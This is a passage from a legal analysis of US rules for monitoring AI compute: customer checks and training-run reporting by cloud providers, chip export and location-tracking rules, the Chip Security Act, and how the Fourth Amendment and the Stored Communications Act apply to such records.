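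Lu points out that if an employee reviews the flagged run before the provider reports it, officials are less likely to exceed the provider's search. But the provider then has to explain why it conducted that review for its own purposes rather than the government's.

### The 2024 proposal on foreign customers

The Commerce Department's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), covered American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. It expressly included bare-metal servers.

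Providers would have had to collect identity, contact and payment details from every new customer, but verify the identities only of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, meaning people who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. They would have had to keep the verification records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. Foreign companies that resold American computing would have had to run similar checks.

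The second part of the proposal required a report whenever a provider knew of a transaction that could result in a foreign customer training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. If a Shanghai company had signed a contract for such a training run on March 1, the provider would have had to report it by March 16. Besides identifying the customer, the report would have included:

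- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- its expected start and completion dates
- information on training practices, including the model of AI chip
- how the customer protected the model weights, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could then have asked for more information about any national security concern, with answers due in 15 days. The proposal set no compute threshold, though the technical conditions BIS planned to publish later might have included one.

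President Trump ordered the identity checks in January 2021, in Executive Order 13984, and President Biden added the training reports in Executive Order 14110. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the training reports but left the order for identity checks in place. BIS could therefore still finalize the checks without a new order, though it appears not to have done so by early December 2026.

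BIS has instead turned to export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Under the rule, in force since November 19, an exporter needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance." That measure is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. If the chips in the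 earlier example reach their stated speed on 16-bit values:

1,000 trillion operations per second × 16 bits = 16,000 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The example's 32,768 chips would exceed that threshold more than 40 times over. But the rule concerns exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't appear to cover chips that stay in Virginia.

The new rule also requires data centers to conduct "robust due diligence on their customers," including on who owns them, according to Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. A data center could do this by checking corporate records and adding up chips, without opening anyone's files. The rule is based on the Export Control Reform Act, whereas the 2024 proposal relied on emergency economic powers.

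### Would the proposal have made providers look?

Lu concludes that the 2024 proposal would not have turned providers into government agents. Providers would have had to report only what they knew, much like Google in *Miller*, and the proposal didn't expressly require them to scan customers' work.

That conclusion may be too generous to the government. The proposal defined "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, which BIS could infer from a provider's "willful avoidance of facts." Each provider would also have had to tell BIS what procedures it used to identify foreign customers' training runs and what tools it used to detect them. BIS could then have assessed the provider's compliance and recommended changes, and reporting no procedures or tools would have made an assessment more likely.

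The penalties would have added to the pressure. The maximum civil fine was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. The rental in the example cost about $142 million, so failing to report it could have brought a fine of about $283 million. To avoid that risk, a cautious provider would have started looking for reportable rentals. A court could compare that pressure with the encouragement in *Skinner*, which was enough to make the government responsible even for optional tests.

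Whether a provider acts as the government's agent matters only if it looks at something the Fourth Amendment protects. Billing records are probably unprotected, so a provider could add up a customer's chip-hours on BIS's orders without conducting a search. The risk of an unconstitutional search grows if the provider has to analyze detailed telemetry, and it is greatest if the provider has to read code or test a model. The proposal could have led to providers reading code or testing models, because a provider can't easily judge from an invoice whether a model would be useful for cyberattacks.

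The government's strongest defense is that the reports concerned foreign customers, and most foreigners abroad have no Fourth Amendment rights. The Shanghai company would probably lose a Fourth Amendment challenge even if its provider had become a government agent. An American engineer whose private messages the provider read in the process might have a better claim. If Congress extended the same duties to American customers, the government could not use this defense for reports about them.

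The government could then argue, under the second half of *Skinner*, that the monitoring was meant to prevent cyberattacks rather than to collect evidence. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police. BIS also weakened its position by explaining that providers should keep identity records for two years so that law enforcement could get them.

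### The conflict with the Stored Communications Act

The SCA doesn't stop providers from collecting information about their customers, so the identity checks are compatible with it. The conflict begins when a covered provider sends a customer's records to BIS. The table compares the proposed report with what an agency could get by subpoena.

| Item in the proposed report | Category under the SCA | Could BIS subpoena it from the provider? |
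|---|---|---|
| Name, address, telephone number and payment details | Basic subscriber records | Yes |
| Network addresses and access times | Basic subscriber records | Yes |
| Beneficial owners | Probably other records | Probably not |
| Chip model | Unclear | Only on a broad reading |
| Number of operations and dates of the run | Other records | No |
| Protection of model weights and past breaches | Other records, or contents if the provider learned of them from stored files | No |

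A standing duty to report is not one of the methods the SCA gives the government for obtaining records. BIS could argue that the duty works like an administrative subpoena addressed to every provider at once. Even if a court agreed, BIS would get only the customer's identity, not the size of the training run.

The SCA's treatment of child-abuse reports supports this reading. Congress wrote an express exception that lets providers give customer records and contents to NCMEC when they file the reports required by law, so it evidently thought the duty to report didn't by itself override the ban on disclosure. The SCA has no such exception for AI training runs.

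The government would cite the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) as its authority, as both executive orders did. IEEPA grants the reporting power described earlier and also shields people from liability for actions they take in good faith to comply with it. The government could argue that Congress would not have provided such broad protection if it had expected other statutes to block the reports.

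That argument probably fails for the details of the training run. The liability shield protects a provider that obeys a rule, but it doesn't establish that the agency had the power to issue it. The SCA is also the later statute and has no exception for economic emergencies, and an executive order can't add one. Still, no court has decided whether IEEPA overrides the SCA.

This conflict is an inference from the two statutes, and it has received little attention. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) discusses privacy and companies' distrust of government monitoring, but not the SCA. In the proposal, BIS responded to earlier comments about European and California privacy laws by asserting that the information was either unprotected or exempt. It didn't identify an SCA exemption there. The trade group i2Coalition, in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure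 Coalition* (2024), asked BIS to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would have reduced the need to inspect customers' work, but providers would still have disclosed customer records by passing on the certifications.

The simplest solution would be for Congress to add an exception to the SCA. Without one, BIS could require the foreign customer to file the report, which the SCA wouldn't prevent. That requirement would be hard to enforce against a company in Shanghai, although BIS could try to bar American providers from serving customers who hadn't filed.

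If BIS had finalized the proposal unchanged, most providers would probably have complied. They would have faced large fines for refusing, and they could have cited IEEPA's liability shield if a customer sued. A provider that wanted neither to comply nor to risk fines could have asked a court to block the rule before the first report was due.

### Encrypted workloads

Lu argues that the government's legal case would be weakest if it forced providers to open encrypted workloads. When customers hold their own keys and use confidential computing, the provider can't read their data, so it would have to build a way in. That would be hard to attribute to the provider's own business purposes, because the provider sells the service on the promise that it can't look. The customer also has a good claim to privacy in the contents, and the provider could object that being forced to write the software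 is compelled speech.

Apple raised the speech objection in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI found another way into the phone before the courts settled the dispute. Lu considers a general backdoor harder to defend than that order, because it would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous training runs. Customers who wanted to hide could also add their own encryption or split up the work.

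The government could reply that it has required companies to design systems for surveillance before. Since 1994, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has made telephone companies build networks that the police can wiretap with legal authorization. But the law excuses a carrier from decrypting a customer's messages unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the key. It is therefore a precedent for requiring cloud providers to be able to produce usage records, but a much weaker one for requiring them to break encryption when they don't have the key.

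The government might not need to break any encryption. The 2024 proposal would have let the Commerce Secretary prohibit, or impose conditions on, the accounts of certain foreign customers who were using American cloud services for cyberattacks. The government could use a similar power to forbid large rentals to foreign customers unless they allowed an inspection. Nobody would have to write a backdoor, and a customer that refused could rent elsewhere. This argument is fairly strong for foreign customers but weaker for American ones, who could argue that the government may not make them give up Fourth Amendment rights to rent computers.

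Inspections could also collect less. Lu suggests on-chip tools that report only whether a customer has complied with a rule. Bernabei and colleagues would also limit what chips record, but their examples include snapshots of model weights. Weights are contents, and often the most valuable thing the customer owns, so a chip that sent them to the government would raise the same objections as a backdoor. A report that a run had crossed a compute threshold would be much easier to defend.

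### Do terms of service amount to consent?

The government doesn't need a warrant if a customer voluntarily consents to a search. Providers often reserve a right to inspect accounts in their terms of service, and courts disagree about whether accepting those terms counts as consent to a government search.

Some courts have treated the terms of service as decisive. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal judge in California held that a OneDrive user had consented to Microsoft's scan of his files by accepting terms that let Microsoft access and disclose them. Other courts have compared the provider to a landlord, who may enter a tenant's apartment to make repairs but can't invite the police to search it. The Sixth Circuit took this approach in *Warshak*, though it said a broad enough agreement might defeat a customer's expectation of privacy. In *United States v. DiTomasso* (2014),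 a federal judge in New York adopted a middle position, finding consent where a provider's policy made clear that it would actively help the police but not where another policy mentioned law enforcement only in passing.

*Lowers* strengthens customers' privacy claims. As ZwillGen explains, the Fourth Circuit held that terms allowing Google to scan files might reduce a user's expectation of privacy but did not eliminate it, particularly against the police. *Chatrie* also supports those claims, because the Supreme Court refused to treat turning on a phone feature as giving up privacy in the data the feature recorded.

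Current cloud contracts probably don't amount to consent to a government search of contents. According to Lu, the terms of Amazon, Microsoft and Google all leave customers in control of their data, and none states that the provider will monitor content for law enforcement.

A clearer contract could produce a different result. A large customer that negotiates its contract couldn't plausibly claim to have clicked past the terms. If it agreed that the provider could report the size and dates of its training runs to BIS, that agreement would probably also satisfy the SCA's exception for customer consent. BIS might try to require this clause in every large foreign customer's contract. A customer could then argue that its consent wasn't voluntary because every American provider had to demand the clause, and the government would answer that the customer was free to rent chips from a non-American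 provider.

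## Is data on the location of AI chips protected?

The Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect data showing which data center an AI chip is in, because a chip that sits in a rack for years reveals little about anyone's private life. Owners may have a stronger argument based on property rights, since officials usually need a warrant to attach a tracker to something a person already owns. That argument is weak if the tracker came with the chip, but stronger if the law makes owners add one to chips they already have. As of early December 2026, no federal statute specifically required tracking of AI chips. Congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act, which would require it, in the annual defense bill, but the act is aimed at exported chips rather than those inside the United States.

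### What location verification produces

Location verification can be as simple as sending an inspector to count chips. The method that has attracted most attention uses timed signals, often called pings. A server at a known location sends a message to the chip, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key so that another device can't answer for it. The server measures how long the reply took. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the whole exchange takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 200 kilometers away:

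2 milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200 kilometers per millisecond = 200 kilometers

The limit rises to 300 kilometers if the signal went by radio, which is faster. Someone hiding a chip can delay its replies to make it seem farther away, but can't make them arrive sooner than the signal can travel. A quick reply can therefore prove that a chip is near Singapore and not in mainland China, but a slow one proves much less because the network may be congested.

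Using several servers narrows the area, but not to a single building. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, assessed these methods in *Tracking AI Chips*. The center estimates that they are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In northern Virginia, a circle of that size would contain dozens of data centers. An inspector could identify the building and match each chip's serial number to a rack.

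The location result goes first to whoever runs the servers, which could be the chipmaker, the chip's owner or a contractor. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would get it only if the company volunteered it or BIS used a subpoena or a reporting rule.

### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already runs such a system, called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, the company announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the free software to help combat smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia gave no start date. The software covers more than 100,000 data center chips and uses signal delays and server readings to assess whether chips are where they should be (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

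Nvidia introduced the software in December 2025 as an optional install. It sent readings such as power draw and utilization to a website that Nvidia hosts. Nvidia may therefore hold usage telemetry as well as location data, and a subpoena for one could easily cover the other.

A customer could argue that Nvidia is acting as the government's agent, because the software can track processors for government audits (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia would answer that it wants to protect its business from smuggling scandals, and courts have accepted much weaker explanations. The customer's argument would be more plausible if Congress made tracking compulsory.

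### What the Chip Security Act would require

In June, Huizenga offered a full text of the Act as an amendment to the House defense bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). This text covers advanced chips, and computers containing them, that fall under US export controls and are designed or marketed for data centers. It excludes ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic.

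Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered products that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether the product has gone illegally to a "destination of concern," meaning a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce chooses. Commerce could accept any of these methods:

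- periodic inspections or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a reliable company, normally one based in the United States, that it still controls the chips and can account for them all
- pings from a trusted server
- another method that gives significant confidence that the chip hasn't been diverted

A company might therefore comply without continuously sending anyone location data. Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) criticizes the inspection option because the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random visits, so a smuggler could rearrange the chips before an inspector arrived. Random inspections would catch more smuggling, but they would be harder to defend inside the United States, where inspectors normally need consent or a warrant unless the industry is closely regulated.

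The duty to report problems has weakened. The version that the House Rules Committee (2025) received in August 2025 required license holders to tell BIS about chips that had been diverted, misplaced or tampered with. The March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip hadn't been diverted. In Huizenga's June text, the final rule only "may" include that duty.

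Commerce could also choose to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered product abroad, which matters more for privacy. It could require anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the products to supply information for the record. The confidentiality rules for other export control records would apply.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could implement the requirements. Feasibility could matter in court as well as in Congress, because a judge deciding whether a tracking rule is reasonable would want to know whether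 it works.

The Act was not yet law on December 4, 2026, but its prospects were good. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) notes that the vote came a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. By July, the Senate was expected to include the Act in its version of the defense bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

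On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled his support for the measure for the first time (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Faisal reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include it in the defense bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but negotiators had not released the final text of this one, which may differ from Huizenga's.

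### Server chips and private life

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protected phone locations because a phone goes almost everywhere its owner goes. A server chip usually goes from a factory to a data center and stays there until the owner sells or scraps it. If Nvidia checked a chip's location every hour for a year, nearly all 8,760 readings would give the same place, and none would show where an employee worships or which doctor she sees.

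Ping data is also much less precise than phone data. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers about 1,257 square miles, more than 300 times the largest area in which Carpenter's phone records placed him at any one time. The Supreme Court has warned against relying too heavily on imprecision, since investigators can combine a rough location with other information. But combining a chip's rough location with a lease or building permit would still identify only a building full of computers.

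A company might have good commercial reasons to keep that building secret, since a map of all its chips would show a competitor how fast it was expanding and a saboteur where to attack. After *Dow Chemical*, commercial secrecy probably isn't enough to make observation from outside the building a search, but it is harder to say whether observing the inside is one. Two older Supreme Court decisions about radio trackers help to show when observation becomes a search.

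### Knotts, Karo and the inside of a building

In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), a chemical company let Minnesota police hide a radio transmitter, or beeper, in a drum of chloroform before selling it to a man the police suspected of making drugs. The police followed the drum by car and by radio signal to a cabin in Wisconsin. The Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have watched the same journey.

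*United States v. Karo* (1984) began similarly. Federal agents learned that James Karo and others had ordered 50 gallons of ether to extract cocaine from clothing, and with the seller's consent they put a beeper in one of the cans. This time they kept monitoring the beeper after the can was inside private houses. The Court held that this was a search, because the agents used the beeper to learn that a particular object was inside a home, which they could not have learned by watching from the street.

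The can also spent time in commercial storage, which is closer to a data center. The beeper showed the agents which storage facility the ether was in, but not which locker. The Court found no violation there, but said the result would have been different if the signal had identified the locker. A ping that places a chip within 20 miles reveals even less than the beeper did. An owner would have a better argument against a system that located chips in a particular locked cage in a shared data center. Still, the men in *Karo* were individuals hiding private property, and a court might give a company less protection for its equipment.

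Someone who keeps a powerful chip in a home workstation would have the strongest privacy claim. A 20-mile circle wouldn't identify the house, but a satellite fix might, and so might the computer's network address if investigators asked the internet provider whose it was. Either would show that a particular chip was in a particular home, much as the beeper did with the object it tracked in *Karo*. Frequent checks could also show when the machine was on, and so when someone was probably awake and working. *Kyllo* protects that sort of detail about a home even when the technology that reveals it is crude. Existing rulings on network addresses would count against the owner, but they didn't involve software that the government had ordered onto the owner's machine.

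Portable hardware could raise a similar problem. If Congress extended location checks to laptops or self-driving cars, the readings would track people's movements, and *Carpenter* would apply almost directly. The Chip Security Act mostly avoids this problem by covering only data center products, though a hobbyist could install one at home.

### Is a required tracker a trespass?

A chip owner might win by showing that the government intruded on their property, even if they can't show an invasion of privacy. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), investigators attached a GPS tracker to a Jeep used by Antoine Jones, a suspected drug dealer, the day after their warrant expired, and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that attaching and using the tracker was a search. Five of them reasoned that the government had physically occupied private property to obtain information, so it didn't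 matter whether Jones's movements on public roads were private.

Karo had lost a similar objection to the beeper itself. The *Jones* majority distinguished his case because he accepted the can with the beeper already inside, while Jones already had the Jeep when officers attached the tracker. Someone who buys a chip with built-in location verification is in Karo's position but has a weaker claim, because Karo didn't know about the beeper and a commercial buyer could read about the feature in the specifications.

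In a separate opinion in *Jones*, Justice Samuel Alito pointed out that the majority's theory would give drivers no protection if the government required carmakers to put a GPS tracker in every car. The majority replied that the *Katz* test of reasonable expectations of privacy would still apply to signals sent without a trespass. That test gives drivers real protection, but the owner of a rack of servers has only a weak privacy claim under it.

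The seller in *Karo* agreed to help, whereas the Chip Security Act would leave the chipmaker little choice. That difference might give the chipmaker a complaint, but it doesn't change what the buyer received. Governments also require many products to carry identifying features. In *New York v. Class* (1986), the Supreme Court held that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in a car's identification number, partly because federal law requires the number to be visible from outside. A chip inside a server isn't visible from outside, so *Class* supports requiring an identifier more clearly than requiring a signal.

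The owner has a stronger case if the tracking requirement comes after the sale, for example if Congress ordered owners to install tracking software on chips already in racks. In *Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the state conducted a search when it made a convicted sex offender wear a tracking bracelet, even though the program was civil. *Grady* involved a tracker on a person's body, but *Jones* also protects "effects," which include chips.

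The government could argue that *Jones* doesn't apply to software, which doesn't occupy property the way a GPS tracker under a Jeep does. But under the reasoning of *United States v. Horton* (2017), forcing a server to report its own location could be a search even though the location isn't private. In that case, the FBI had used software that made the computers of visitors to a child sexual abuse website send their network addresses to investigators. The Eighth Circuit held that this was a search because the defendants had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the contents of their computers, even if they had none in the addresses.

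The Act mostly avoids this problem because its main requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a product. It wouldn't normally affect a chip already in a Malaysian data center until the chip changed hands or left the country. Huizenga's text also gives Commerce a broader power to verify, "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate," the location of products already exported. An owner could fairly argue that this phrase doesn't authorize Commerce to require new software on existing machines.

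Timing also matters in individual investigations. In August 2025, Reuters reported that American officials had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might end up in China. If an official installs a tracker with the seller's consent before the buyer owns the servers, *Karo* is the closer precedent. If the buyer already owns them, *Jones* is closer, and an American buyer could argue that the official needed a warrant.

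### Trucks, boats and scooters

Governments already require businesses to track some of their equipment, and four appeals courts have considered whether they may.

| Equipment | What the rule required | Who could see the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-distance trucks | Location at least hourly while moving, to within about a mile on duty and ten miles in personal use | The trucking company, and inspectors on request | Upheld |
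| Charter fishing boats | Location at least hourly, even on private trips | Federal fisheries agency | Struck down |
| Maine lobster boats | Location every minute while moving | Fisheries regulators | Upheld |
| Rental scooters in Los Angeles | Start, end and route of each trip, without the rider's name | City transport department | Rider's challenge dismissed |

In the truck case, *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Department of Transportation* (2016), drivers challenged a rule requiring electronic devices that record how long they drive. The Seventh Circuit assumed that this recording was a search, but held that it was reasonable because trucking is closely regulated. Drivers had kept paper logs for decades, and many had falsified them to hide dangerously long shifts. The court accepted that automatic records were necessary to stop this. It also found the rule limited enough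 to substitute for a warrant, because the rule gave drivers notice of what the devices would record and its purpose was to enforce limits on working hours.

The charter boat owners won in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. Department of Commerce* (2023). The Fifth Circuit held that the federal fisheries statute didn't authorize the tracking rule, and that the agency had acted arbitrarily by failing to properly address privacy objections or justify the costs. The court did not resolve the Fourth Amendment question, but it took the owners' argument from *Jones* seriously because the rule made them put a tracking device on their own boats. It also doubted that charter fishing was closely regulated in the way commercial fishing might be.

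The First Circuit reached the opposite result for lobster boats. Maine requires those with federal permits to carry a tracker that stays on, and lobstermen complained that it recorded their location even on personal trips. The court treated lobster fishing as closely regulated and found that the rule satisfied the *Burger* conditions. Maine has regulated lobster fishing since the nineteenth century, and it wanted the data to manage the fishery, including by identifying where boats might encounter endangered whales.

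In *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* (2022), a rider sued over the city's requirement that scooter companies share trip data as a condition of their permits. Without relying on close regulation of the industry, the Ninth Circuit held that the rider had no reasonable expectation of privacy because he had voluntarily given his location to the scooter company. It distinguished *Carpenter* because a phone stays with one person, while someone else may rent the same scooter an hour later. *Chatrie* has since weakened the reasoning about voluntary disclosure, but the distinction from *Carpenter* still seems sound. It also fits chips well, because a chip in a cloud data center may serve many customers in a week and doesn't travel with any of them.

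A rule for chips would be easier to defend than these rules in some ways. Trucks and boats carry people, so their records show where people sleep and spend their free time, and courts still upheld two of the rules. A chip rule could collect far less precise data. Smuggling also gives the government a strong argument that the rule is necessary, because smugglers can falsify shipping papers as easily as drivers can falsify logs. And if Congress passed the Chip Security Act, the rule would have the express statutory authority that the Fifth Circuit found missing for charter boats.

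The main difficulty is the exception for closely regulated industries, which decided the truck and lobster cases. Running a data center in the United States requires no federal license comparable to a fishing permit, and AI development probably doesn't qualify as closely regulated either. Exporting advanced chips is more likely to qualify, since companies often need a license for each destination and have had to keep detailed records for years. A chip rule could also resemble the charter boat rule if it made owners send data straight to a federal agency at all hours, without suspicion of wrongdoing or a chance to object. It would be closer to the truck rule if owners kept the readings and BIS could demand them when it had a reason.

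### Chips abroad and chips in the United States

The government has much more freedom to attach conditions to exports. The Supreme Court held in *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904) that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. An exporter that objects to a tracking condition can sell its chips domestically instead. The foreign buyer usually has no Fourth Amendment claim, and it receives the chip with the tracker already installed.

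American companies that operate data centers abroad are in a stronger position, because the Fourth Amendment protects them from searches by the US government there too. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that US officials don't need a warrant to search an American's property overseas, but the search must be reasonable. A location check on exported hardware would probably meet that standard. The Act could avoid this dispute by letting Commerce accept a company's periodic statements that it still controls its chips. Such statements are more like the reports banks file about large cash payments than like a tracker attached to a car.

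Huizenga's text provides that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to apply its requirements to covered products inside the United States. The clause wouldn't prohibit Commerce from tracking domestic chips under another law. But the Act's requirements and record-keeping powers concern products that go abroad, and Commerce would struggle to find authority for a general domestic tracking rule in the existing export statutes. The *Mexican Gulf* decision shows how a court might respond if Commerce tried to impose one. If BIS has a legitimate export control reason, it can still subpoena a particular company for the location of its chips.

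Congress could pass a domestic rule, but whether it was constitutional would depend heavily on how Congress wrote it. If new chips had to answer pings accurate to 20 miles, their buyers would probably have no good Fourth Amendment objection. If the company in the earlier example owned its 32,768 chips and had to install software on all of them to report to BIS every hour, it could rely on *Jones* and *Horton* to challenge the rule, and the government probably couldn't fall back on the exception for closely regulated industries. Congress could instead require the company to report every quarter how many chips it has at each address. This would give the government more precise locations than the pings, with much less legal risk, but the government would have to trust the company's count or send someone to check it.

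## Which records fall outside existing protection, and how could that change?

Existing law gives the least protection to records held by chipmakers, landlords and electricity utilities. The Stored Communications Act doesn't usually cover these companies, so they can give records to officials without waiting for a subpoena. A subpoena can also obtain detailed logs from an AI company that runs its own chips, whereas the same subpoena to a cloud provider would produce only basic subscriber records. And a cloud provider can sell usage records to a private buyer, who can resell them to an agency. Congress narrowed similar gaps for individuals' bank records in 1978, but none of the main proposals discussed here would close all the gaps for compute records.

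### What a chipmaker can volunteer

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software shows the company where customers' chips are and how heavily they are used. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for that information, the Stored Communications Act (SCA) probably wouldn't stop Nvidia from handing it over. Section 2702 of the act bans only electronic communication services and remote computing services from voluntarily disclosing customer records, and selling chips doesn't make a company either one.

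A customer could argue that Nvidia is a remote computing service when it stores and analyzes the readings on its website. The argument is plausible for a dashboard that chip owners choose to use for their own purposes. It is weaker for location checks that Nvidia requires to combat smuggling, because Nvidia is processing that data mainly for itself.

The closest precedent favors the chipmaker. In 2002 JetBlue gave a Pentagon contractor about five million passenger records for a security study, and passengers sued. A federal judge in New York held in 2005 that the SCA didn't apply, because an airline that takes bookings online sells flights, not communication or computing services.

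The Fourth Amendment is unlikely to fill this gap, since the location of a server chip reveals little about anyone's private life. Nvidia also has reasons to cooperate, because it needs export licenses and BIS treats companies more leniently when they disclose their own violations. Once officials have the records, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal confidential business information without legal authority, but it doesn't limit how the agency itself may use it.

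### Companies that run their own chips

A company that trains models on its own chips has no outside provider, so section 2703 of the SCA doesn't limit what an agency can subpoena from it. As a result, no rule requires the agency to show more than relevance before seeing the company's most detailed records.

A company couldn't protect its own records by moving its chips into a separate subsidiary. A subsidiary that served only its parent wouldn't be offering computing to the public, and an agency could subpoena the parent anyway. If an agency subpoenaed a company such as Google, which both rents out chips and trains its own models, the SCA would restrict access to the log of a customer's job but not to the log of an identical job the company ran for itself in the same building.

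### Records that reach the government through a buyer

Because section 2702 bans disclosure of customer records only to governmental entities, a provider could sell a list of its customers' monthly chip-hours to a market research firm. The firm isn't a covered provider, so the SCA wouldn't stop it from selling the list to BIS.

If the agency had arranged the sale, the customer could argue that the firm was only a conduit and that the provider had knowingly given the records to the government. The argument would be much harder to prove if the firm also had investors and chipmakers as clients.

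Agencies already buy comparable data. In a letter that Senator Ron Wyden released in January 2024, the National Security Agency confirmed that it bought netflow records, which show when computers exchanged internet traffic, which computers were involved, and how much they sent, but not the content. The Defense Intelligence Agency had told Congress in 2021 that it didn't read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to buy phone-location data. *Chatrie* makes that position harder to defend, although the Supreme Court didn't consider purchases. Agencies could defend buying chip-hour records more easily than buying location data, because customers probably have no Fourth Amendment protection for chip-hour records.

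The main obstacle to such sales is commercial. A large cloud provider that sold its customers' records would risk losing customers who spend far more than any data buyer would pay.

### How far contracts can fill the gaps

Providers' standard promises mostly protect customer content. Lu reports that Amazon promises to disclose it only when a law or binding government order requires it, and that Microsoft responds only to valid legal process. A bill for chip use isn't customer content, so a customer who wants the same protection for usage records has to ask for it.

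A company spending over $140 million could reasonably ask its provider not to sell or voluntarily disclose its billing records, telemetry or chip locations. It could also require the provider to delete detailed telemetry after, say, 30 days. Deletion may be the most effective clause, because a provider can't hand over readings it no longer has, even under subpoena. The clause would need exceptions for preservation requests and for any law that requires the provider to keep records.

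Buyers of scarce chips have less leverage over the chipmaker, and a utility that supplies everyone under a standard tariff may not negotiate at all. A contract also doesn't bind the government, so a record holder that receives a valid subpoena must obey it whatever it promised the customer. Courts also generally won't enforce a promise to conceal a crime.

Suing over a broken promise can be difficult too. JetBlue's passengers relied on its privacy policy, but the judge dismissed their contract claim because they had not suffered a financial loss. An AI company could avoid that problem by agreeing in advance with the holder of the records on a sum the holder would owe for an unauthorized disclosure, as long as the sum was a reasonable estimate of the harm and not a penalty.

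### Electricity records

Electricity readings are the nearest substitute for compute usage records that courts have examined closely. In the leading case, the Seventh Circuit's *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a residents' group challenged smart meters that a city-owned utility in Illinois was installing, partly with an $11 million federal grant. The meters recorded each home's consumption every 15 minutes, and the city kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless connection, but it recorded the same data.

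The court held that collecting the readings was a search. Appliances draw power in distinctive patterns, so the readings could show when people slept, when they were out and which appliances they owned. This made the readings at least as revealing as the heat image in *Kyllo*.

The city argued that residents had voluntarily shared this information with their electricity supplier. The court replied that the city was the supplier, so no third party was involved. It also doubted that the third-party doctrine would apply even if the utility were separate from the city, because people who need electricity at home don't meaningfully choose to be monitored.

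However, the court found the search reasonable. Utility employees collected the readings without entering anyone's home or looking for crimes, and city policy required a warrant or court order before the utility could give them to the police. The meters also helped the utility restore power after outages and charge less at times of low demand. The court warned that it might decide differently if a city took readings more often or made them more accessible to law enforcement.

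Both warnings would apply to a program for detecting AI training. The method described earlier needs at least two power readings a second, or 1,800 in each of Naperville's 15-minute intervals, and officials would collect them to identify a particular activity. But the *Naperville* decision started from the privacy of the home, which doesn't extend to a data center. A court would probably treat a data center's power use more like the layout of Dow's chemical plant.

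Investigators who want existing records also have a more favorable precedent. In 2011 the Eighth Circuit let them obtain a home's traditional meter readings from a utility without a warrant. In *Naperville*, the Seventh Circuit distinguished that case because the residents were challenging the city's original collection of the data. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, noted that *Naperville* may also stop applying once smart meters come into general public use.

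State law can offer more protection. In 2025 a California judge stopped Sacramento's public utility from routinely telling the police which homes used a lot of power, because a state privacy statute prohibited it. An AI company could leave the utility with less to disclose by generating its own electricity on site, but an agency could still subpoena the company's own meter readings.

### The bitcoin miner survey

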